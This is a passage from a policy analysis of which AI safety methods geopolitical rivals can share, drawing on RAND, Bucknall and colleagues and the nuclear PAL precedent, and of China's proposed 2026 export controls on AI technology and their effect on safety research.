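Most likely, large companies with their own cloud services will often sell their best model and give away smaller ones, while start-ups will keep releasing their models openly for longer. DeepSeek has said it intends to keep doing so. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* points out that the Party leadership could still overrule them all.

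Chinese companies may keep publishing safety methods even when they withhold model weights. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, in 2025, the same year it first kept a flagship model closed. A classifier like this reveals little about how to build the main model, so releasing it gives rivals little advantage whether or not the main model is open. A closed developer may even have more reason to publish its safety tests, because customers can't examine the model themselves.

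Keeping the weights private would still make it easier to hide bad results. Outsiders would have to test the model through its API, and the developer could cut off their access. In the invented example, if the chance of discovery fell from 60% to 40%, the developer would do better to stay silent. Some research on the newest models would also become harder. The Peking University team that studied why safety training wears off had to retrain its models repeatedly, which it could do only because other developers had published the weights.

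## Which safety methods rivals can share without giving away an advantage

A company that publishes a safety method may help its competitors, and governments have a similar worry about rival countries. How much a rival gains depends on the method. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents makes a model safer but does little else for it, while a technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

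### How sharing can do harm

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, gives three examples of how safety research can be dual use:

- **Training on human ratings** can teach a model any values the raters hold, including Communist Party ideology.
- **An evaluation of cyberattack skills** can also help a developer train those skills into a model.
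- **Interpretability research** has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These are no safer, but they are cheaper to run, which would especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks that rivals take when they work together on safety:

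1. **The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere.** A country may want to be the only one to benefit from such an advance, or may not want anyone to make it.
2. **It may help the rival catch up.** This mainly worries a country that is ahead.
3. **It may reveal other national secrets.** To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
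4. **It may give the rival a chance to do harm.** The rival could hide a backdoor in jointly built software or misuse shared computing power.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
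| Protocols (agreed procedures and best practices) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on, but they don't advise against the other two areas. They compared only the risks, so work on evaluations could still be more valuable than work on protocols. The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include tests of whether a model makes false statements and far more sensitive tests of whether it can help build a weapon.

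The ratings are for rivals who cooperate, and publishing a method carries different risks. Foreign readers of a paper don't get access to the author's computer systems, so they can't plant a backdoor there. But criminals and terrorists can read the paper too, so anyone who publishes a method has to consider how it could help them.

### A method of training on human preferences

Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback only as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance, and cite Safe RLHF, the Peking University method, on this point. They don't rate training methods, but their four risks still apply to a method like this.

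Training on human preferences makes models more useful as well as safer, so sharing a method for it can give a rival an advantage. How much the rival gains depends on what it already knows. A Peking University team published its code and data, so a Chinese researcher who explains the team's method to an American developer today gives away almost nothing. Sharing an unpublished improvement would help a rival more.

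The other two risks are smaller. The preference data might reveal what a company's customers ask about, but it needn't contain national secrets. The Safe RLHF paper acknowledges that someone could reverse the training objective to produce a harmful model, though people who can train models have other ways to do that.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

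One way to judge the 2% is to convert it into time. Suppose a rival's models improve by 50% a year on some measure of capability. A one-off gain of 2% would then save the rival

$$\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 1.5} \approx 0.049 \text{ years}$$

or about two and a half weeks. A gain of 20% would save more than five months. RAND thinks a lead of even months could be important, so by this measure the first technique is probably safe to share and the second may not be. In practice, nobody can be sure of either percentage until the rival has tried the technique on its own models.

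### A benchmark for dangerous knowledge in biology

A benchmark on making a pathogen more dangerous might include 500 questions, an answer key, and the prompts testers use to get the best performance from a model.

A benchmark measures a model without improving it, but developers often work to raise their scores on a difficult test. That is welcome if the test rewards safe behaviour, but not if it rewards dangerous knowledge. Someone trying to build a model for weapons work could use the score on such a test to see whether the model was getting better. Sheehan warns that there can be a fine line between testing for a capability and building it.

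The prompts could also help a rival make its models more capable, because a new prompting technique that a tester shares may improve performance on many kinds of task. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

Sharing the questions and answers carries the greatest risk. To write them, specialists have to identify the hardest steps in making a dangerous pathogen, and the answer key explains how to get past them, which would help a terrorist as much as a rival state.

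Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the benchmark's list of topics, its scoring rules and the way experts checked the questions, while keeping the questions, answers and prompts private. This would also keep the questions out of training data. But foreign developers would then have to write their own questions or trust someone else's results.

Secure testing environments, in which one side supplies the model, the other supplies the questions, and both see only the score, may eventually be a better solution. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that can keep test data private this way. General software for running evaluations is already much safer to share. The British government's Inspect, which Shanghai AI Laboratory has used, contains no secrets about biology unless someone adds them.

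### A tool for verifying claims about training

Two countries might agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, or to keep certain data out of its training. Each would then want a way to check the other's claims. A verifier takes a model and a named dataset and checks whether the developer trained the model on that dataset. This is a narrower task than investigating what data the developer used.

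This narrowness keeps the first two risks low. A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. The parties can also agree in advance what it may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly surveillance aircraft over their territory using only approved sensors of a set resolution.

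The third risk is greater, especially if inspectors have to enter a data centre, where they might learn how its security works as well as how many chips it has. American export controls could make Chinese companies particularly reluctant to let foreigners count their chips. Some proposed designs avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the details of the chips.

The fourth risk is that one side could build a hidden flaw into a verification tool that lets it cheat. Developers could make this harder by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Openness makes a verification tool more trustworthy, although it can make a biology benchmark more dangerous. Joint development also helps, because neither country is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone.

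The main problem is that few such tools are ready to use. Methods for checking how computing power is used are at an early stage, and they would have to withstand physical tampering by the chips' owner. For now, rivals would mostly share the work of inventing these tools.

### A procedure for reporting incidents

A procedure for reporting incidents is the easiest of the four to share. It has to define what counts as an AI incident, which incidents are serious enough to report, and who receives which information. None of this helps anyone build a stronger model, and rivals can write the procedure without access to anyone's systems or secrets.

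Countries may still try to shape the rules for their own benefit. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese bodies have used trade rules favouring international standards to make foreign companies in China follow standards that suit Chinese companies, though they say such misuse is the exception. In AI safety, a country might similarly push for a definition of "incident" that leaves out the failures it finds most embarrassing.

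The United States could learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to design a system.

The reports are much more sensitive than the procedure, because other companies may have the same weakness. Any incident channel between governments would therefore need rules on how much detail to send before the affected companies have fixed the problem.

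### What happened with nuclear locks

The best-known precedent for making an enemy safer is the permissive action link (PAL), a device that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon unless they have the right code. It reduces the risk of a rogue officer or a thief setting off a weapon, which also benefits the owner's enemies. The earliest PALs were little more than locks in a weapon's control and firing systems.

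In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explain that both sides clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation. Early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

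China got a different answer about two decades later. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1982. His hosts asked for help with PALs. He took the request back to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

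Ding's study emphasizes how engineers pass a technology on. They can describe a simple lock in a document, but more advanced PALs may encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, or disable the weapon if someone tampers with it. Engineers have to adapt such a system to the weapon, relying partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down.

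Hands-on help is therefore harder to share than a written description, and it requires considerable trust on both sides. Officials can remove secrets from a document before sending it, but they have much less control over what their engineers reveal when answering questions in a workshop. The country receiving help may also have to show those engineers its own weapon designs.

RAND also says that earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on PALs, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Hecker's account complicates the claim about China, because Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories for a decade by 1982. But those visits were mostly about basic physics and energy, and Agnew was the first Westerner to see Lop Nur.

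The treaty could also explain the refusal. It wasn't in force when the United States shared PAL designs with the Soviet Union, so officials did not face the same legal objection. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that tacit knowledge alone explains the different outcomes.

The United States did give China hands-on help with a less sensitive subject. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards, methods of measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can secretly divert it. Five Chinese scientists had completed long stays there by July 1994, and Hecker writes that they formed the foundation of China's safeguards system. He led Los Alamos for much of that period, so he has some interest in the programme looking successful. Still, the training shows that rivals can share tacit knowledge when the subject is far enough from weapon design.

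Such cooperation can also end. Ten years ago, China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which hosts talks between Chinese and American experts, says that strategic competition has since derailed their official engagement on nuclear security.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments protect very little by refusing to discuss safety methods that are already published. Anyone can download Safe RLHF or Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard, so no government can keep them from a rival, whereas the United States could keep PAL technology from China because it was secret.

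But a published method isn't always easy to use, and the obstacles are often the ones that made advanced PALs hard to share:

- **Know-how.** A team that followed the published report on SafeWork-R1 would still have to recognise when training is going wrong. Working alongside the original researchers would probably help more than reading another paper. In 1981 the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen gave a Chinese vice-premier similar advice about science in general, telling him to send young researchers abroad for at least a year.
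- **Computing power.** Rivals could build a shared computing cluster for researchers who can't afford to run large models, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner might use it to develop something harmful.
- **Access to a model's internals.** Americans can download the weights of many Chinese models, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American ones. An American company that wanted Chinese help with a method that changes how its model works inside would have to give a rival's researchers special access to its model, much as a country might have to show foreign engineers the inside of a warhead.

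The PAL case is therefore more relevant to direct technical help than to published papers. A government that wants to protect its lead in AI has more reason to worry about long visits and access to unreleased models than about a conference talk on a published technique.

A government that installs permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, wants them to work and keeps control of the weapons, whereas users of open-weight AI models can remove the safeguards. Sharing a safety method can prevent accidents among people who want to use it, but it does much less against people who want to remove it.

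### Whether safer models make rivals bolder

Even a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities could increase the overall risk. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, and says they might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". More controllable AI would be more appealing for use in the military and critical infrastructure. China would become a stronger competitor, and systems that were safer but still unreliable might cause a crisis or an accident that spread beyond its borders.

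American officials similarly feared that if Pakistan had PALs, it would feel able to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, which would raise the overall risk.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose each use of an AI system has a probability *p* of causing a serious accident, and people use it *n* times a year. The expected number of accidents is *np*. If a safety method cuts *p* by a fraction *f*, accidents still increase if use grows by a factor of more than

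$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If Sheehan's "25 percent safer" means 25% fewer accidents per use, sharing the method would reduce total accidents as long as it caused use to grow by less than a third. A method that cut accidents per use by 90% would reduce the total unless it caused use to grow tenfold or more.

Growth in AI use offsets a safety method's benefit only if the method caused that growth. If competition would have doubled the use of AI anyway, the method still prevents accidents. The main question is therefore whether safety concerns are currently holding deployment back. They don't seem to hold back chatbots and open-weight models in China very much, since developers release most models without published safety results. Better safety training would probably speed up those releases only slightly.

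The objection is more convincing for military systems, power grids and other uses where buyers insist on reliability. A method that makes an agent dependable enough to run part of a power grid removes one of the main reasons not to use it there. A test that shows when an agent isn't ready does less to encourage its use, although operators could become overconfident in an agent that passes.

Another argument for sharing is that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most American methods on their own. RAND partly accepts this but replies that even a short delay could be valuable, particularly if AI progress speeds up. Nuclear history partly supports the case for sharing. The Soviet Union stopped helping China's nuclear programme in the late 1950s, yet China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Hecker thinks the split even helped the programme, because China had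 to rely on itself.

Delaying a rival's access to safety methods also creates risks. The rival may already be running agents while it works out how to contain them, and an accident could affect other countries. Sheehan adds that silence makes each side assume the other is neglecting safety to win the race. Withholding a method is therefore most justified when it would greatly improve a rival's models or open up dangerous new uses, and the rival is unlikely to discover it soon.

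Sheehan says that future breakthroughs in testing and safety may just as well come from China, and that the US lead assumed in most of the American debate is far from guaranteed. If China made such breakthroughs, its officials would have to decide what to share with the United States, and they could use their export rules to withhold methods.

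## Chinese rules on sending AI technology and findings abroad

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or needs a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries invited comments on the proposed bans and licence requirements until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with MOFCOM since the day of the announcement.

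The catalogue dates from 2001, and officials had already revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version, which the draft would amend. The catalogue already covers a little AI, but its entries on AI interfaces and personalised recommendations predate today's large models. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) explains that the 2020 revision added these entries, and that it drew attention because ByteDance was under pressure to sell TikTok.

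### What the draft would ban and what it would license

Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones. The AI entries include 6 bans and 17 restrictions, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. Several of these entries cover tools that safety researchers build or use. The descriptions below follow Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm.

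| Technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that check whether content is AI-generated, used against risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese network data | Ban | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Other detectors of AI-generated content | Licence | At least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Hiding information in images and video (steganography) | Licence | High performance |
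| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | Ban | Meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Meets set benchmarks |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban | Used in those settings |
| Agent technology for planning, using tools and working with other agents | Licence | Meets set thresholds |

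Other restricted entries cover chip design, computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages. These are much less relevant to safety research.

The entry on vulnerability discovery is hard to limit to attackers' tools, because a program that finds flaws in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. Whether a tool needs a licence depends on its performance, so the most effective defensive tools would be the ones that need permission.

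The draft has no separate entry for a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Such a model could need a licence as a vulnerability-discovery tool, or because it ranks among the world's best at a specialised task. Officials could also treat it as malicious-code technology and ban its export altogether. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a system's intended use may affect how officials classify it, which would favour a coding model over a purpose-built attack tool. But a developer whose model can both write code and carry out attacks would want to know how officials will classify it before publishing the weights.

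### When a large model needs a licence

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten.

Besides the final weights, core technology includes important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and techniques for improving training or making the model run faster (ChinaTalk, 2026).

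Press reports disagree about whether a model's size or leading capability is enough to bring it under the controls, or whether it must also have been trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described controls on models that used such data and reached either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. An Associated Press report published by KSL, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, treated size or a leading capability as sufficient. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists the thresholds separately from the data rule.

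The legal analyses support the reading that each condition applies separately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that a model can qualify for an exception to the rule on important data and still need a licence under the other conditions. If the conditions applied only in combination, a developer could release a model of any size without a licence by keeping important data out of its training.

China's cyberspace regulator defines "important data" broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Exporting a model trained on such data and offered as a service would require a licence, and exporting one trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be banned. These rules apply even if the raw data stays in China.

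A model can be exempt from the licence requirement if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data. The important data must also not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field concerned or reappear in the model's output, and the developer must take security measures. If the share is measured in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data. A safety team that met the other conditions could therefore probably add a modest set of real attack records from Chinese power companies. A second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain.

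**Computing power.** No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. One reason is that many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as

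$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. By this formula, it would reach the threshold only after about 175 trillion tokens of training. If all its parameters were active, 7 trillion would be enough.

The threshold of 2 trillion parameters already affects the leading Chinese developers. ChinaTalk names four models above it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. More will probably follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could keep a model just below the threshold, although the model might be worse as a result.

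The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft would accept rankings from major testing organisations and industry platforms in China or abroad, but it names none of them. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, training efficiency or "safety performance". According to ChinaTalk, a top-ten place on any one of these could be enough.

A model could therefore need an export licence because it is unusually safe. Suppose a developer makes a model better at refusing dangerous requests, and the model rises from 12th to 8th on a recognised safety leaderboard. Its weights might now need a licence, even though it is no more capable than before. The unchanged model could also drop to 11th the next month if three rivals released safer models. This would be a strange result, because officials justify the rules as protection against AI getting out of control.

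### How a controlled model can still reach foreign users

How the rules treat a restricted model also depends on what the foreign user receives. According to the Ministry of Commerce's official questions and answers (2026), the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
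| In a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| By open release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| By private delivery of the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The table assumes that the model isn't banned and that its weights aren't already public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry hasn't fully defined lightweight deployment, so a company can't rely on calling its product an "on-device model".

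These distinctions affect foreign safety testing. An evaluator in London could query a restricted model through its API without an export licence. If the evaluator wanted a private copy of the weights before launch, perhaps to study the model's internal signals, the developer would probably have to apply for a licence. The ministry promises automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, and a test on the evaluator's computers might qualify. But the official answers don't mention safety testing, and waiting for a decision could use up the time for testing before launch.

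### Public material, open releases and registration

The controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. According to Akin, this exemption covers all the AI entries, so even a published version of a technology on the banned list would be exempt.

The exemption doesn't clearly cover publishing something for the first time. For restricted technology, the ministry offers an automatic licence for open-source releases, which it says would basically allow export as soon as the company reports it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes this in English as letting exports "proceed upon registration". Companies would get similar treatment when they build their own data centres abroad, have chips made there, or help write international standards.

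Akin describes these automatic licences only for restricted technology. A developer therefore can't count on exempting an unpublished technology on the banned list by putting it online, because the open release would itself be an export.

The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports that members of WAICO, the intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, need for training, technology sharing and common rules. A Chinese institute might therefore find it easier to give an unpublished testing tool to a WAICO member than to an American laboratory, although the ministry hasn't explained what the support would involve.

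Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any technology on the proposed list. Registration isn't a licence, and its official purpose is to show the government what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. It is required when an exporter does any of the following:

1. transfers ownership of the technology abroad
2. licenses technology in China for use abroad
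3. lets a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology in China
4. exports in another situation that MOFCOM specifies.

Exports begun but not finished by 16 October also count. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they must identify the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate its value. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks could include open releases and sharing within a corporate group.

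The rule on foreign control addresses situations like that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. After MOFCOM examined the deal, China's planning agency led a security review that reversed it. ChinaTalk argues that under the new approach, officials could require an export licence for such a sale even if the company had moved abroad. A foreign buyer of a Chinese start-up's agent-safety tools could face the same obstacle if the tools used listed technology.

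So far, registration doesn't seem to have stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Its source is a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which has an interest in showing that the system works. Even so, the report is good evidence that companies treat open releases as requiring registration.

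ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to publish large models before the licensing rules become final, because published models would be exempt. Alibaba still kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November, evidently because its commercial reasons outweighed this incentive.

### Five safety products under the draft

Alignment papers that are already public, such as *Safe RLHF*, can be shared abroad freely. Most new ones could be too, because no entry covers alignment in general and academics usually test their methods on models far below the thresholds.

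The rules are less clear for a paper by the developer of a model above a threshold. Core technology includes techniques for improving training, which could cover a detailed account of how the company trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. If so, the company might need a licence before it submits the paper. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases but doesn't mention first publication in a journal or at a conference. It says it wants to support international exchange, so officials probably don't intend to review conference papers, but a cautious company lawyer might still ask to delay one. A paper would be barred only if it disclosed unpublished technology on the banned list, such as a working method for generating malware that evades detection.

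A benchmark's ordinary test questions and scores could be exported freely, since none of the AI entries covers them. This includes questions about whether a model lies, flatters the user or resists shutdown. A cyber benchmark could need a licence if it came with a powerful tool for finding vulnerabilities, and exporting one that included a banned malware generator would be prohibited.

A biology benchmark would be harder to share because the draft's biomedical section would ban exports of technology for giving pathogens new functions or for passing them repeatedly through hosts to change them. An answer key that explained these techniques in enough detail could fall under the ban. Akin describes the public-domain exemption as applying to the AI category, so the benchmark's developers couldn't safely assume that it covers biology too. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI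 Technology Export Controls* (2026) adds that the exceptions for other biomedical platforms and products don't apply to pathogen technology. The developers could still share the benchmark's topics and scoring rules without the answers.

Alibaba's published guard model, Qwen3Guard, would be exempt. A new guard model with 8 billion parameters would normally be exempt too, because that is 1/250 of the parameter threshold. But if it reached the top ten on a recognised safety test, officials would have to decide under the ranking rule whether a filter counts as a "large model" at the global leading level.

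If they decided it did, the developer would get an automatic licence to release the guard openly, but would need an ordinary licence to deliver the weights privately to a foreign bank. The guard would be barred only if it fell under a prohibited entry, for example because its developer had trained it on core data.

The draft measures deepfake detectors by accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of fakes they catch. For example, a detector might examine 1,000 videos, 200 of them fake, and catch 194 of the fakes but wrongly flag 8 real videos. Its recall would be 194/200, or 97%. It would also have correctly cleared 792 real videos, so its accuracy would be (194 + 792)/1,000, or 98.6%.

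The detector's recall is below the 98% threshold at which an ordinary export licence is required, so it could be exported for general use without one. But it exceeds 95% on both measures, so its export would be banned if its developer built it to deal with risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese network data.

A detector's score can vary widely from test to test. One that catches 99% of familiar fakes may catch only 80% of those made with a new image generator, and Akin's summary doesn't specify which test would count. It is also unclear whether a company could offer a controlled detector to foreigners through an API, since the ministry's exemption for online services refers to large models. A published detector would be exempt from both entries.

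A new safety-trained model with more than two trillion parameters would need a licence before its weights could be exported, however good its safeguards were. Kimi K3's weights would be exempt because they are already public. The licence would be automatic for an open release, but a company that sold the weights to a single foreign customer would need an ordinary one. The company would need neither licence to let foreigners use the model through an API. If the developer had trained the model on core data, exporting the weights would be banned.

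How much the "automatic" licence restricts releases depends largely on how officials handle applications. If they approve every complete application, the licence is mainly paperwork. If they can delay an application or ask for more information, they could hold back a release without announcing a ban. Developers will learn which is true only from the final rules and the first applications.

### A newly found software flaw

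The proposed catalogue covers technology for finding software flaws but has no entry for the flaws themselves. Those fall under China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Independent researchers don't have the same duty, but the rules limit what they may tell other people.

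Suppose a Chinese team uses an AI model to find a flaw in an American web browser. The rules affect each possible recipient differently:

- **The browser's maker.** The team may tell the company, even though it is foreign.
- **Other foreign organisations.** Until the flaw is public, the team may not tell them. That would include a foreign AI safety institute that wanted to study how the model found it.
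- **The public.** The team must normally wait until the maker has a fix. To publish earlier, it has to consult the maker and report to the authorities, who assess the risk.
- **Anyone who wants attack code.** The team may not publish or provide a program made specifically to exploit the flaw.

Once the maker has a fix, the team can normally publish a description of the flaw along with the fix. During major national events, the team also needs consent from the Ministry of Public Security.

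Delaying publication of a flaw until there is a fix is common in many countries. The Chinese rules differ in how early the state learns of flaws and in the ban on telling other foreign organisations. Critics have long worried that Chinese intelligence agencies could exploit a flaw after it is reported to the ministry and before it is fixed. The rules' stated purpose is to get flaws fixed.

These rules matter for AI research because a list of flaws that a model has found can help outsiders judge its abilities. Z.ai withdrew such a list for GLM-5.3. The list may have broken the rules if some of the flaws had no fix yet, but the company could probably have kept it online if they all did. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that officials ordered it, since Z.ai may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to how well its model could find targets.

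Flaws in AI models fit these rules poorly. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards exposes a weakness, but that weakness isn't clearly a vulnerability in a network product, and a developer can rarely remove it with a single fix. It is unclear whether a Chinese researcher who finds such a prompt in DeepSeek's model may tell a foreign laboratory before telling DeepSeek. If the prompt also lets an attacker steal files through an agent, the case for applying the rules is much stronger.

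### Data, secrecy and travel

Safety findings often contain data that has its own export rules. A report on how people misuse a chatbot might quote their conversations, and a dataset for training on human preferences might include personal details. According to Mondaq, sending data abroad can require a government security assessment, a standard contract or certification, depending partly on whether the data counts as "important". Only some industries have detailed criteria for what is important, and the car industry is the furthest ahead. Researchers can often avoid these requirements by removing personal details or sharing only totals, but outsiders then have less evidence to check.

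China also controls exports through the Export Control Law, which covers dual-use and military items. Han Kun's *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies, distinguishes this law from the technology catalogue, with which it only partly overlaps. Under the law, a Chinese person who gives a controlled item to a foreigner can count as exporting it, and controlled items include related technical data. A researcher could therefore break the law by explaining controlled technology to a foreign visitor in Beijing. The new AI entries are in the technology catalogue, so this rule wouldn't automatically apply to them. Laboratories that host foreign researchers will still need to check which system covers their work.

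Secrecy law mainly affects people who work for the state or on classified projects. The revised *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, in force since May 2024, requires people in classified posts to get approval before they travel abroad, and restrictions can continue for a time after they leave the post. The law also provides for protecting "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Test results at a state body could count as work secrets, so a researcher there might reasonably ask permission before discussing them with foreigners.

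The evidence for wider travel limits is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, but it relied on unnamed sources. Even an informal warning could make it harder for researchers to share unwritten know-how, though it would have much less effect on published papers.

### Whether the rules are mainly about safety

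MOFCOM gives safety as the main reason for the AI controls. It says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use technology such as automated malware to attack critical infrastructure, and that controls help keep AI under human command. It also says that other major economies have similar controls, that the proposal isn't aimed at any country, and that most AI technology will remain free to export.

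Others emphasize competition more. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that supports the proposal, says China has moved from fearing foreign restrictions to guarding its own "core family assets". It describes the controls as leverage against American chip restrictions. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" because it targets industries where China's advantage is growing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty.

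ChinaTalk's classification of the entries suggests that the motives for the controls vary. It treats those on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, those on cyber tools and sensitive training data as more about state security, and those on detectors and agents as somewhere in between. It also cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated intellectual property as part of national security, so Chinese officials may not separate the two as sharply as foreign analysts do.

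The draft makes open release of weights easier than private delivery, which fits neither explanation well. If officials mainly feared terrorists, they would worry more about weights that anyone can download than about a private copy for a foreign bank. If they mainly wanted to keep valuable technology at home, open release would also be the worst outcome. The most likely reason is that officials still want the commercial and diplomatic benefits of openness. Even so, the licence would give them advance notice of each release and a legal basis for tightening the rules later.

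The October draft would put models into roughly three tiers. Models below every threshold could be exported freely, more advanced ones would need a licence that is automatic for open release, and those trained on core data couldn't be exported. This is close to the tiered governance of open-weight models that Cheung and Wang described earlier in 2026. Mondaq also mentions July reports of talks on graded controls for frontier models, covering both weights and core training data.

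The draft sorts models mostly by size, rank and training data, which are poor measures of danger. A 2-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if it couldn't help with weapons, while a much smaller model that could help might be exempt. Tiers based on tests of dangerous capabilities would be more useful for safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are one possible template. Officials would then need tests that developers couldn't easily manipulate, and they may have favoured size because it is simple to check.

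### When the rules could become final

Earlier revisions suggest that the final catalogue may take months. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a draft from 2 January 2025 that officials completed on 15 July, about six and a half months later. They completed a January 2023 draft that December. If Announcement No. 48 follows a similar timetable, the final version would appear between late April and September 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until it took effect.

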